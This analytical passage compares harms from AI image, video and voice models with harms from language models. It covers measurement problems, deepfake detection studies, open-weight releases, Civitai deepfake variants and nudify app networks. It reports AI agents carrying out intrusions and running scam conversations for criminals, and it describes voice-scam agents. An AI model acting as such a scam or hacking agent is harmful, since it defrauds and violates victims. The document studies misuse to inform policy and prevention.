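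Harm per dollar depends as much on the unit of harm as on the development cost. If harm is measured in images, Grok's output dominates and a ransomware attack on a hospital isn't counted. If it is measured in dollars lost, sexual images account for very little, because few of the people they hurt lose money. The largest AI-related loss in the FBI's data, from investment scams, can't be assigned to either image and voice models or language models, because those scams mix media. If harm is measured in lives lost, the documented numbers are small and the model's role is often disputed.

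Government agencies put a money value on a life when they weigh safety rules, but there is no accepted value for the harm done by a fake nude of a schoolgirl. Converting all harms into money would mean choosing one, which is a moral judgement, and a single ratio would make that judgement look like a measurement.

Comparing harm per dollar also favors newer models, because people have had less time to misuse them. Stability AI paid to train Stable Diffusion once, in 2022, and people have been able to misuse it ever since, while a language model released last month has had little chance to do harm. A company can stop further harm from a hosted model by withdrawing it, but people can keep misusing a model they have downloaded, so its harm per dollar can keep rising.

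### Harm per user and per use

Measuring harm per user, as the share of a model's users who abuse it, avoids the cost problem. That share is probably close to 100% for a nudify service. It is probably tiny for a general chatbot, but the companies that could calculate it don't publish the figure. Nobody has the data to calculate it for downloaded models. Download counts wouldn't be enough, because one copy might be used by a single hobbyist while another might run a website with thousands of customers.

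Harm per use is a more practical measure because investigators can sometimes sample a model's output. For example, the Times estimated that at least 41 percent of the images Grok posted were probably sexualised pictures of women, a high rate for a general product. But the rate depends on what counts as a use, and would be much lower if it included Grok's answers to ordinary questions.

No comparable sample exists for text, because an outsider would need access to private conversations to make one.

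Rates can also mislead when one product is far bigger than another. If a service handles a billion requests a day and one in a million is abusive, it produces 1,000 abusive outputs a day. A nudify app with 100 customers a day, each making one picture, has a much worse rate but a tenth of the total. The rate is more useful for deciding which feature to restrict and the total for finding where most of the victims are, and neither requires knowing what the model cost to train.

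Of these measures, harm per use probably comes closest to what people mean when they call a model dangerous. But all of them require a reliable count of the harm, and the available counts track press coverage better than the harm itself.

### What the incident counts measure

The study by Marchal and colleagues is the only main count of misuse that sorts cases by medium in detail. They began with a commercial-style monitoring tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, then searched by hand for more articles. After they removed duplicates and out-of-scope cases, 191 remained. The table of media has 258 entries because one case can involve several tactics or media. For example, a campaign that used fake profile pictures and fake posts could count under both images and text.

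Their search terms may have affected the balance. The list included "deepfake", a word for fake pictures, video and sound, but no equivalent word for fake text. It also named ten models or model families, of which six were mainly language models, such as GPT and Claude, and four made images or video. It included no voice-cloning products. These choices would skew the results in different directions, and it isn't clear which had the most effect.

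Marchal and colleagues suggest that fakes of real people were so common in their collection because photos and recordings are easy to find online, which makes such fakes easy to produce, and because the press may find them more interesting. They think that uses with no human audience, such as disguising malicious code, were probably undercounted. Only three entries in their breakdown of goals concerned cyberattacks. The collection ended before the Grok episode and before AI agents were breaking into networks for criminals, so it is a poor guide to either kind of model in 2026.

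The count does not adjust for severity, so the $25 million Hong Kong video call has the same weight as a case in which consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to write flattering news stories for her campaign website.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* covers more years. Systems built to generate video, voices or images now account for about half of its reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022, and deepfake video is the largest single category of system. This appears to strongly support the claim that image and voice models cause most of the harm.

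The tracker's incident counts are weaker evidence than they look, because incidents that don't involve image or voice models don't necessarily involve language models. The tracker covers every kind of AI, including driverless cars and facial recognition, and only about half of its incidents were intentional. A language model sorts the reports into categories, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. Voluntary reporting is probably a bigger problem than the sorting, because cases that nobody submitted are missing from the data. The categories also don't separate cheap models from expensive ones.

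The MIT tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, whose editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton sorts these entries into ten groups, including 27 entries for scams and impersonation, 25 for influence operations, 12 for synthetic sexual abuse, 11 for chatbots linked to self-harm or violence, and 11 for AI agents and cybersecurity. Another 12 concern privacy and fake media without a fraud motive. The scam, influence, sexual abuse and fake media groups make up 51 percent of the total, which is close to the share in the MIT tracker but doesn't independently confirm it, since both use the same database.

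Atherton warns against reading the sizes of the groups as frequencies, and the Kosovo entries illustrate why. After reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press and worked backwards through older cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 influence entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. If he had spent those weeks on Brazilian phishing emails, the same three months would have produced a different picture of AI misuse.

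The scam entries skew towards harm that people can see or hear. At least three describe a clone of a relative's voice, and most of the others involve a fake picture or video, often of a politician or celebrity. Few concern scams run mainly through text, although scam centres use text more than any other medium, according to the companies that ban them.

The OECD's monitor also relies on media reports, so it shares many of these weaknesses. All these sources draw on the same kind of news coverage, which may be why they agree that fake images and voices are prominent. They show that such misuse is widespread, but not that it is more common than misuse of text. They also can't provide the harm figure needed to calculate harm per dollar.

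Marchal and colleagues propose a shared pool of anonymised misuse data, like the aviation industry's pool of safety information. It could include cases that never reach the press. Calculating misuse rates would also require companies to report how many requests they handle, and even then the pool would not cover downloaded models.

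## Why small models were enough to do harm

A fake photo, a fake voice and a fake email cost almost the same to generate, so price alone can't explain why misuse of image and voice models was so visible. Another explanation is that these harms needed little capability, so a small model could do nearly as much damage as a large one. The argument has four premises:

1. A fake nude injures the person shown as soon as it exists or someone shares it, whereas most harmful text does nothing until somebody acts on it.
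2. Harm begins once a fake is good enough to deceive or humiliate, and better quality adds little after that.
3. The input is public. A few photographs or a few seconds of speech are enough, and many people have posted that much online.
4. The models gave their users a large marginal uplift, meaning that people could do much more harm with them than with the tools they already had. Forging a face or a voice used to take skill, but writing a scam email did not.

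### Harm without further steps

A fake nude does harm as soon as someone posts it in a class group chat, but most harmful text requires further steps. Instructions for making a poison hurt nobody until a reader obtains the ingredients and follows the instructions correctly, and a phishing email achieves nothing until the recipient clicks and the sender uses the stolen password. Each extra step can fail, so if an attack has three steps and each succeeds half the time, only one attempt in eight succeeds.

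The harm of a sexual fake also depends less on whether viewers believe it than the harm of other fakes does. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults, who judged pornographic deepfakes made without consent to be extremely harmful. Labelling these videos as fictional didn't make them seem less wrong, though it made other deepfakes seem substantially less wrong. In a follow-up, people judged pornographic deepfakes to be as harmful as real nudes shared without consent. If a label doesn't remove the harm, the harm can't depend only on viewers believing the video is real. These results are onlookers' opinions, though, not measurements of harm to victims.

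*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) similarly reports that others were more likely to blame and shun women over deepfakes, even when they knew the content was fake. Many women preferred silence to reporting because they saw legal action as inaccessible or risky. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that people often keep their first emotional reaction to an image after learning that it is fake, so exposing the fake may not restore the victim's standing. Part of the harm therefore still depends on how other people react, but the abuser doesn't have to do anything more to cause that reaction.

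It is more doubtful that a fake nude does harm merely by existing. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) discusses a thought experiment in which someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman, and neither she nor anyone else can ever find out about it. Kirkpatrick argues that the maker still wrongs her by usurping her authority over the use of her image. But on this view the act wrongs her without harming her, and Kirkpatrick concedes that some people will see it as closer to a private fantasy. Documented harm begins only once somebody shares the picture, threatens to share it or discovers it.

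### How good a fake has to be

Listening experiments give the best evidence that cloned voices are good enough to deceive. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with the commercial service ElevenLabs and recruited 604 listeners. About half the listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that AI was involved. They answered "same person" about 80 percent of the time when one clip was real and the other was its clone, but rarely when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. The other listeners judged whether single clips were real, and correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices.

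The 80 percent matters more for fraud, because the target of a scam call usually isn't listening for a clone. Listeners were more accurate on longer clips, and the average clip lasted about five seconds, so a target might recognize a clone during a long call.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. Their 50 listeners labelled 58 percent of clones and 62 percent of real voices as human, which was not a statistically significant difference. A second group of 50 also labelled clones and real voices as human at nearly equal rates. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues.

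Both studies used strangers' voices, so neither shows whether a mother would mistake a clone of her son's voice for the real one. Knowing his voice should help her detect a clone, but sobbing and a bad phone line could hide its faults.

The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on 138 speech systems. Players caught 71 percent of the fakes, slightly fewer than in a similar 2021 study, but they called 36 percent of real recordings fake, up from 27 percent. Their ability to separate real from fake therefore fell, because if they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well. Müller and Choong conclude instead that people have simply grown more suspicious and are no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. The two studies used different fakes, and probably different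 real recordings, so some of the change may come from the material.

Results for pictures and video vary more. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on a deliberately difficult set of photographs and Midjourney pictures, and they were right 54 percent of the time. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 viewers judged 36 clips and got 60 percent right. They spotted most of the videos animated from a still image but fewer than half of those made from a written prompt. In *DF26* (2026), by contrast, the clips that fooled people most often were animated from the first frame of a real video. The type of input therefore seems to matter less than the particular generator.

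Accuracy on fakes alone can mislead, because someone who calls everything fake catches every fake. The table compares how often people labeled fakes as fake with how often they labeled real material as fake. A gap of zero means they couldn't tell fakes from real material.

| Experiment | Fakes called fake | Real material called fake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices, 2021 study repeated by Müller and Choong | 73% | 27% | 46 |
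| Voices, Müller and Choong | 71% | 36% | 35 |
| Cloned voices, Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 28 |
| Cloned voices, Lavan and colleagues, first test | 42% | 38% | 4 |
| Video animated from a still, *Synthetic Realities* | 79% | 36% | 43 |
| Video from a prompt, *Synthetic Realities* | 43% | 36% | 7 |
| Video, hardest generator in *DF26* | 25% | 24% | 1 |

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower result. In its experiment, 22 people judged 16 openings of scam calls, and only 37.5 percent of their answers were correct, which is worse than guessing. But the experiment used just two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than synthetic speech in general. Neither synthetic voice was a clone of a real person.

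Many of these tests used commercial products, so not all of them show that *cheap* models are good enough. In Müller and Choong's results, players caught 61 percent of fakes from commercial services but 77 percent of those from the family that includes F5-TTS, the open voice model whose final training run cost about $2,000. More expensive products may therefore deceive better. But nearly a quarter of that family's fakes still passed, which can be enough for a scammer who makes a hundred calls. Cheaper video models have caught up further. The hardest generator to detect in *DF26* was a version of LTX, and Kamachee and colleagues list the LTX family among the open-weight models that people disproportionately use for sexual content.

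Fakes made with older tools could sometimes deceive people too. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor as a local official who admits to taking a bribe, then used DeepFaceLab, an open-source face-swap program, to replace his face with another actor's. Viewers who received no warning rated the fake as no more likely to be a deepfake than the original film.

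In the same experiment, 275 participants rated the official's guilt on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 among people told in advance that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 in a control group whose version had noise over the confession. The warning removed only about 60 percent of the video's effect. However, the official was fictional, and some viewers may have treated the video as part of a story rather than as evidence. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* similarly reports that a warning combined with a voiceover undermining the accuser's credibility cut the effect by only about half.

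A crude fake can humiliate its target even when everyone recognises it as fake, which is hard to explain with any theory based on deception. A sexual image may humiliate at a much lower quality than it would need to deceive. Fakes about someone's conduct can also do damage after people recognise them. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

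The claim that extra quality adds little is the weakest of the four. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), people tend to find video deepfakes more accurate than crude fakes and are more willing to share them. Clark and Lewandowsky recall a fake video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his people to surrender. It was so poor that it probably fooled few viewers, but a better one might have done real damage. People who make sexual images have also moved to video as the models improved, which suggests that convincing still pictures did not give them everything they wanted. If extra quality does bring diminishing returns, it does so within a single medium, and the point at which this happens depends on what the abuser is trying to do.

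### Less material and less skill

In December 2019 the journalist Timothy B. Lee made a deepfake that combined Mark Zuckerberg's face with a *Star Trek* character. The Daily Dot reported that he collected hours of video of Zuckerberg, worked for two weeks and spent several hundred dollars, but the result was still imperfect. Editing a still picture by hand took less computing but more practice. Kamachee and colleagues describe the image generators of the time as unstable, with output that was often easy to spot, and even the most accessible ones required considerable expertise.

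By 2023 a reporter could send the company HeyGen a two-minute video and get back a double that spoke whatever the reporter typed. Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023) says this required no special skill. Clark and Lewandowsky later made a fake confession by a vegan influencer from a single three-minute video of an actor. The change was greater for sexual images. According to Kamachee and colleagues, early misuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities, until tools such as DreamBooth and inpainting made it possible to work from a yearbook picture or a few family photos. Nudify apps then reduced the work to minutes. By 2025 a Reddit user was claiming that an Instagram photo could be turned into a fairly realistic sexual video in ten minutes.

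Demand for tools this easy seems either to have existed before them or to have grown with them. The research firm Graphika counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate imagery in September 2023. Many of those visitors may have made nothing, and the figure does not measure the number of victims. But few of the visitors are likely to have had the skill or patience to make such images by hand.

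Voice cloning also needs little material. Barrington and colleagues made each clone from just two recordings. Such recordings are easiest to find for politicians, influencers and voice actors, as Sharma and colleagues point out, but a short social media video is enough for anyone else. A magician used ElevenLabs to clone Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall and was paid $150. The uplift in that case may have been small, because a good impressionist can imitate a president. Impressionists don't practise the voices of private individuals, so the uplift should be much larger for calls to families that imitate a relative.

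Misuse of text models can also rely on public material. The automated phishing system that Heiding and colleagues tested drew on what people had put online about themselves. But one photograph identifies a person, whereas a single short message rarely does. The Iranian exile group that had Claude imitate an activist's writing supplied about 8,400 of his posts, although it may not have needed so many.

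Text models added a lot for criminals who lacked the skill to write a good scam email. Going by the click rates in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, a criminal who could only have sent generic emails would gain 42 clicks per 100 emails from the model, while one who could already write like the experts would only save time. Someone who doesn't speak the target's language gains more than either. Image models also only save time for skilled photo editors, who could already make convincing fake nudes. How much a model helps therefore depends on the user as well as the medium, and models helped most with fake nudes because so few of the people who wanted to make them had the skill.

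Fake video may add less to political deception than people often assume. The misinformation researcher Gillian Murphy led a study of whether deepfakes can create false memories. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports her view that the findings did not show a "uniquely powerful threat" compared with existing misinformation, although a deepfake might have more effect if it went viral or was especially memorable.

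### Harder cases

Defamatory text can injure someone as soon as people read it. A false post accusing a teacher of abuse can do harm without a payment route or a stolen password, so it is more like a fake nude than a phishing email. Kugler and Pace note that people see more harm in a defamatory deepfake than in a defamatory written story, but that is a difference of degree. Text models have probably been less important in defamation because anyone could already write a lie. They can produce lies in greater volume, or fabricate a document that makes a lie look better supported.

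Whether a harm depends on belief also matters in defamation law. In a legal analysis of deepfake pornography, Abigail George argues that realistic sexual deepfakes qualify as false statements of fact because they purport to reveal the truth about someone's body and private life. Kugler and Pace think the law should treat them like real intimate images shared without consent, rather than as defamation. George's approach fits a fake that people believe, but it fits much less well when people at a school pass round a picture that everybody knows is fake. The argument that fakes do direct harm is most distinctive in such cases.

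A cloned voice fits the explanation less well than a fake nude does. A clip that defames someone, like the fabricated recording of the school principal, can do harm on its own, but otherwise the clip is only one part of a fraud. The caller also needs a script, the right phone number, a plausible emergency and some way to collect the money. Even the Biden robocall needed a telephone company to carry it, and regulators fined that company $1 million. So voice cloning took little skill or material, but most of its harm required several further steps. That may be one reason distress calls account for such a small share of recorded AI-related fraud losses. Extortion with a fake nude requires some of the same steps, because the offender has to reach the victim and make a threat.

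Malware has to work when a computer runs it, though no person has to believe it. One wrong line may stop a program from doing anything, while a fake photo with a badly drawn ear can still hurt someone. Model capability should therefore matter far more for code than for pictures, and it should keep mattering as targets improve their defences. But attackers don't always need difficult code. Russian military malware, for example, used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write commands, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

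Scams that last for weeks are the most troublesome case. A human scammer can write any single message in a fake romance or investment chat, because none requires much ability. The difficulty is the labour of answering hundreds of people promptly and remembering what each one said. A text model adds most here because it can hold many such conversations at once, as Claude did on the Chinese studio's dating apps.

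If a small open language model can do the same work tolerably well, then low capability was enough for a serious text harm too, and it can't explain the difference between media. Few cases involving cheap text models have been documented, but nobody has a good count of such use, so this is weak evidence that the models were inadequate.

### When the model carries out the steps

If text did less visible harm than fake images and voices because people had to carry out the remaining steps, the difference should shrink as language models carry out those steps themselves.

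Improving a model would matter more for long tasks than for short ones. If a model completes each of a task's *n* steps with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. If, for illustration, a better model raised *p* from 0.90 to 0.99, success would rise from 90 to 99 percent on a one-step task and from 35 to 90 percent on a ten-step task. Real attackers can retry failed steps and correct a model's mistakes, which would make the difference smaller. Still, further progress should add little to a face swap that already works and much more to an intrusion.

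The 2026 record partly fits this explanation. AI agents did nearly all the work in some of the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed. In the dating-app case, a model also did most of a long job rather than drafting single messages. These are the kinds of harm we would expect to grow if the explanation is right. It is harder to tell how much they grew, because the companies' reports also became longer and more detailed, and some of the increase may come from better detection.

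The malicious hacking that Anthropic found did not involve Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. If harm from text simply rose with capability, the most serious attackers should have used the strongest models. Stronger safeguards, restricted access and higher prices could have kept them away, or the weaker models may already have been good enough for attacks that relied on stolen passwords and unpatched software. If so, extra capability adds little beyond a certain level, even for multi-step crimes, and cheaper models will reach that level.

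The Grok episode fits the argument about effort better than the one about small models. A frontier company's product made the kind of edits that nudify apps had offered for years, but users no longer had to find a separate service or upload anything. The explanation can show why a cheap model was enough for this abuse, but not that its low cost caused the abuse.

Voice and text fraud are also becoming harder to separate. Bhatti and colleagues describe earlier research on ViKing, a system that connects a language model to a speech generator and a telephone line and conducts the scam call itself. In controlled experiments, it extracted sensitive information at substantial rates. Another system, ScamAgent, keeps track of a conversation over many turns and breaks a malicious goal into smaller tasks. In such a call, the synthetic voice gets the target to listen and the language model generates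 the replies. With either system, scammers still have to receive the stolen money and move it out of reach, which depends heavily on bank accounts and people willing to use them.

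## Who could control the models once they existed

A low capability threshold can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could make near-photographic pictures four months before Stable Diffusion 1 appeared, yet there is almost no record of people using it for sexual abuse. OpenAI kept its model on its own servers, while Stability AI gave its model away. This suggests that release and distribution may matter more than the medium or the cost of training.

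### Two image models, four months apart

OpenAI tried to prevent misuse of DALL-E 2 at several points. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, and checked generated images for sexual content. Users had to verify an email address and say how they planned to use the model, and OpenAI suspended suspicious accounts. Other researchers later got the model to produce some sexual images despite these measures. But Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of specific people.

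Stability AI took precautions too, but none gave it lasting control. It ran a trial with early users, attached a licence that restricted use, and supplied a filter for sexual output. A company can hardly enforce a licence against someone who runs a model at home, and users could switch the filter off. The model had also been trained on LAION-5B, a huge set of web images that included pornography and some child abuse material, so it could produce sexual images from the start.

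The comparison is useful because demand for such images can hardly have changed between April and August 2022. It can't show which decision mattered most, though, because the training data, access and monitoring all differed. Open access also let anyone fine-tune Stable Diffusion on photographs of one person. The cost of training differed too, but it probably had little direct effect. If Emad Mostaque's guess is right, DALL-E 2 cost nearly seven times as much to train as Stable Diffusion, but abusers would still have got it free if OpenAI had published the weights.

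Misuse of Stable Diffusion is also easier to find than misuse of DALL-E 2, because researchers can count the variants that people publish but can't search OpenAI's servers. Still, people in online communities traded methods for misusing Stable Diffusion, and they would probably have traded methods for DALL-E 2 if any had worked reliably.

### What happened when Stability AI filtered its data

Comparing Stability AI's later models comes closer to isolating a single cause, because the company published the weights of all of them. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on images filtered to remove adult content. Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tuned variants of each generation on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing image models adapted for sexual content. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

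| Generation | Sexual images in the training data | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per non-sexual variant | Non-sexual variants (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Stable Diffusion 2.x had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than its predecessor. But it also had about 80 times fewer non-sexual ones, so most of the drop reflects a general lack of interest in the model. With its predecessor's mix of sexual and non-sexual variants, it would have had about 460 sexual variants instead of 186.

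The filter may have caused part of that unpopularity, since Reddit users complained that the model couldn't make sexual pictures. They also found it bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and in users' preferences may also have contributed.

SDXL, from July 2023, is weaker evidence. Its technical report doesn't disclose whether Stability AI filtered the training data. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to training on sexual images after the complaints, citing the rise in sexual use. They may be right, but if that rise is the evidence that the data changed, it can't also prove what the change did.

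Filtering a later version also doesn't affect copies of an earlier one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that around the start of 2025, people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

### Models made to depict one person

Hawkins and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, studied what people had built on these open models. (Hawkins also worked at Google DeepMind, which develops hosted image models.) They collected every variant on Civitai that its maker had tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024, and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four in five were LoRAs, here trained on one person's appearance.

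Hawkins and colleagues call all of these variants "deepfake" variants because each is meant to depict an identifiable person. Not all are for sexual images. Makers tagged 14.5 percent "sexy" and well under 1 percent "nude" or "nsfw". These tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people and makers therefore had reason to avoid such tags. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they can't tell how many downloads led to NCII or how many people were victims.

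Some variants tagged "Celebrity" depicted people who were not celebrities. Over 1,000 variants had an Instagram tag, and one of them depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted women, mostly actresses and musicians. Those 100 accounted for only about a tenth of all downloads.

One user had uploaded 975 variants, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Tips on the site came to roughly $1,500 for the whole collection, or about 4 cents per variant, so tips can't have motivated many uploaders.

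Using names and descriptions from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers labelled by hand 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, an open image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. About 2,080 of the variants depicted identifiable people, and 96 percent of those people were women. These variants made up 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion sample and 29 percent of the Flux sample. In December 2024, 44 percent of Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted identifiable people.

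Uploads of celebrity variants jumped in the month Flux came out. By the end of the year, the Flux deepfakes in the Civitai sample had 722,000 downloads, almost as many as the 759,000 for Stable Diffusion, which had been available two years longer. Some users may have switched models, but the jump in uploads suggests that a better open model also brought new activity.

The site that hosted a variant seems to have mattered as well. Deepfake models made up 11 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai and 0.3 percent of those on Hugging Face, although both sites offered the same base models. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Civitai's rules covered the pictures on its pages, so someone could upload a model of a real woman as long as the sample images weren't sexual. The two sites also attract different users, which may explain much of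 the gap. People downloaded Hugging Face's explicitly labelled sexual Stable Diffusion models about 412,000 times a month, but almost none of those models depicted an identifiable person.

*Deepfakes on Demand* is also the source of an often-repeated claim that a deepfake variant takes as few as 20 images and 15 minutes to make. Hawkins and colleagues took the number of images from makers' descriptions and a guide on Civitai, and the time from a YouTube tutorial. They didn't test either figure. Some of the most popular variants used about 200 images, and the tutorial assumed a powerful consumer graphics card. But even a day's work would cost very little compared with the $600,000 Stability AI spent on the original model.

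### Which open video models people use for sexual content

Kamachee and colleagues asked whether the same pattern was emerging in video. They identified ten families of open-weight video models by searching Hugging Face for general-purpose models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups. Most had no usable counts, so they used six Reddit forums, Civitai, and a site that archives models removed from Civitai.

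Each family's ratio is its share of the search results for sexual content divided by its share of the results for other content. A ratio above 1 means the family was more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. For example, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40.08 percent of the results in three sexual Reddit forums and 15.79 percent in three ordinary ones, which gives a ratio of 2.54. The table shows six of the ten families.

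| Model family | Mentions on Reddit | Variants on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no figure |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use the first four disproportionately for sexual content. The evidence is good for Wan, which scores above 1 on all three measures. The other three families score above 1 on only one measure each, and LTX-Video is far below 1 on the other two. Wan made 94 percent of the sexual videos counted on Civitai, but it also made 91 percent of the rest, so its lead there mainly reflects that nearly everyone on the site used it.

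The researchers also searched Reddit for Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted video generator, which deliberately allowed some sexual content, and found a ratio of 0.58. In that comparison they give ratios of 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion, rather than 2.54 and 1.90. Both figures are lower by the same factor, as they would be if the researchers had divided the numbers of results instead of the shares. Grok's 0.58 should therefore probably be compared with Wan's 1.39. They collected the data in November 2025, a month before people began using Grok's photo editor to sexualize photos of real women.

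All these ratios use sexual content in general as a proxy for NCII, so they include videos of invented people and consenting adults. This is reasonable for judging what a model can do, because making a sexual video of a consenting adult requires nearly the same capabilities as making one of a victim. It is less reliable for estimating how much abuse takes place. A Reddit search result can also be a question or complaint that doesn't correspond to any video.

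Developers released all ten families with open weights, so that decision can't explain why people used Wan heavily for sexual content and Mochi 1 hardly at all. Reported safeguards don't explain it either. Mochi 1's developer reported none, while Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered sexual images out of Wan's training data. Wan may have been better or easier to adapt, but the study didn't measure this.

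Wan is stronger evidence against training cost as the explanation. If it did cost millions of dollars to train, it is popular for sexual video more because it is free to download and alter than because it was cheap to train.

### From the developer to the paying customer

Most people who make a fake nude never handle a model file. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describe the businesses that make this possible. A developer publishes a model, and others adapt it and share the results on a hosting site. An operator builds a nudify service, rents servers, buys advertising, lists an app in the official stores and takes card payments. The paper cites an audit of 85 nudify websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

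The link between developers and nudify services is the least documented. Ding and colleagues know of no study showing which models nudify apps use, because the operators don't disclose it. If many of these apps still use face-swap programs older than Stable Diffusion, better safeguards on Stable Diffusion would not have affected them. The case against open-model developers is therefore stronger for the variants on Civitai than for nudify apps.

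In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 linked apps and web domains that hid sexual deepfake generators behind everyday tools. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) summarises the investigation, which drew on research by Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics. One app, Viefur, offered to turn photos of pets into portraits. When someone installed an app, it sent a server details including where the user had come from, and the server then selected either the harmless version or the explicit one. Arriving through a sexual advertisement on Facebook or Instagram appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version.

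Bouchaud traced 444 app records and more than 84,000 matching advertisements since January 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. On 11 September, only 27 of the apps were on Google Play and 21 in Apple's App Store. Bot Mutiny puts the combined downloads of those on Google Play at more than 350,000, though users who downloaded an app may not have seen its explicit version.

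WIRED linked the network to Chinese developers and KeLing Technology Limited, a company registered in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED asked about them. Apple told WIRED that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had swapped in pornographic content afterwards (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight*). Google had already removed most of the apps on its store.

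Apple's reviewers may well have seen only a harmless app, but Meta ran the ads that revealed its purpose. Bouchaud found that the network kept buying ads under false names after Meta banned KeLing from advertising in 2025. After WIRED shared its list of domains, Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts.

Other audits suggest that Meta missed material it could have recognised. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of the ads in its sample promoted websites or publishers that Indicator's journalists had already reported to Meta. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported that the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, had studied 210 Facebook pages with ties to GatherOne, an agency that places Chinese advertising on Meta. Of those pages, 43 had run more than 7,600 ads for apps that make non-consensual images of women.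 The group suggests that Meta tolerated GatherOne because the agency brings in so much business. Meta told Bloomberg that it takes aggressive steps against such apps.

Estimates of the size of this trade vary widely. The watchdog's January 2026 count, which Ding and colleagues cite, covered 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, which together had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. By October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) listed 135 apps with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. The trade can't have grown that much in nine months. The totals cover everything people did with each app, and the average of 41 million downloads per app suggests that the newer list includes some very popular general-purpose editors.

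Test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could download dozens of the apps with or without parental controls, and apps that the stores later removed still worked on the test phones. Tate (2026) reports in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* that San Francisco's city attorney had sent the two companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July.

Authorities have also targeted the websites that publish the finished images. On 14 September 2026, prosecutors in New York seized 12 domains under a court order. The sites had published deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people without their consent, according to *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026). Most were female public figures, including actors, politicians and athletes. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports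 that the case began with a complaint from a woman who found herself on the sites. Prosecutors had not charged anyone, and District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged that many similar sites were still running. He described the companies that host such material as a sensible place to start.

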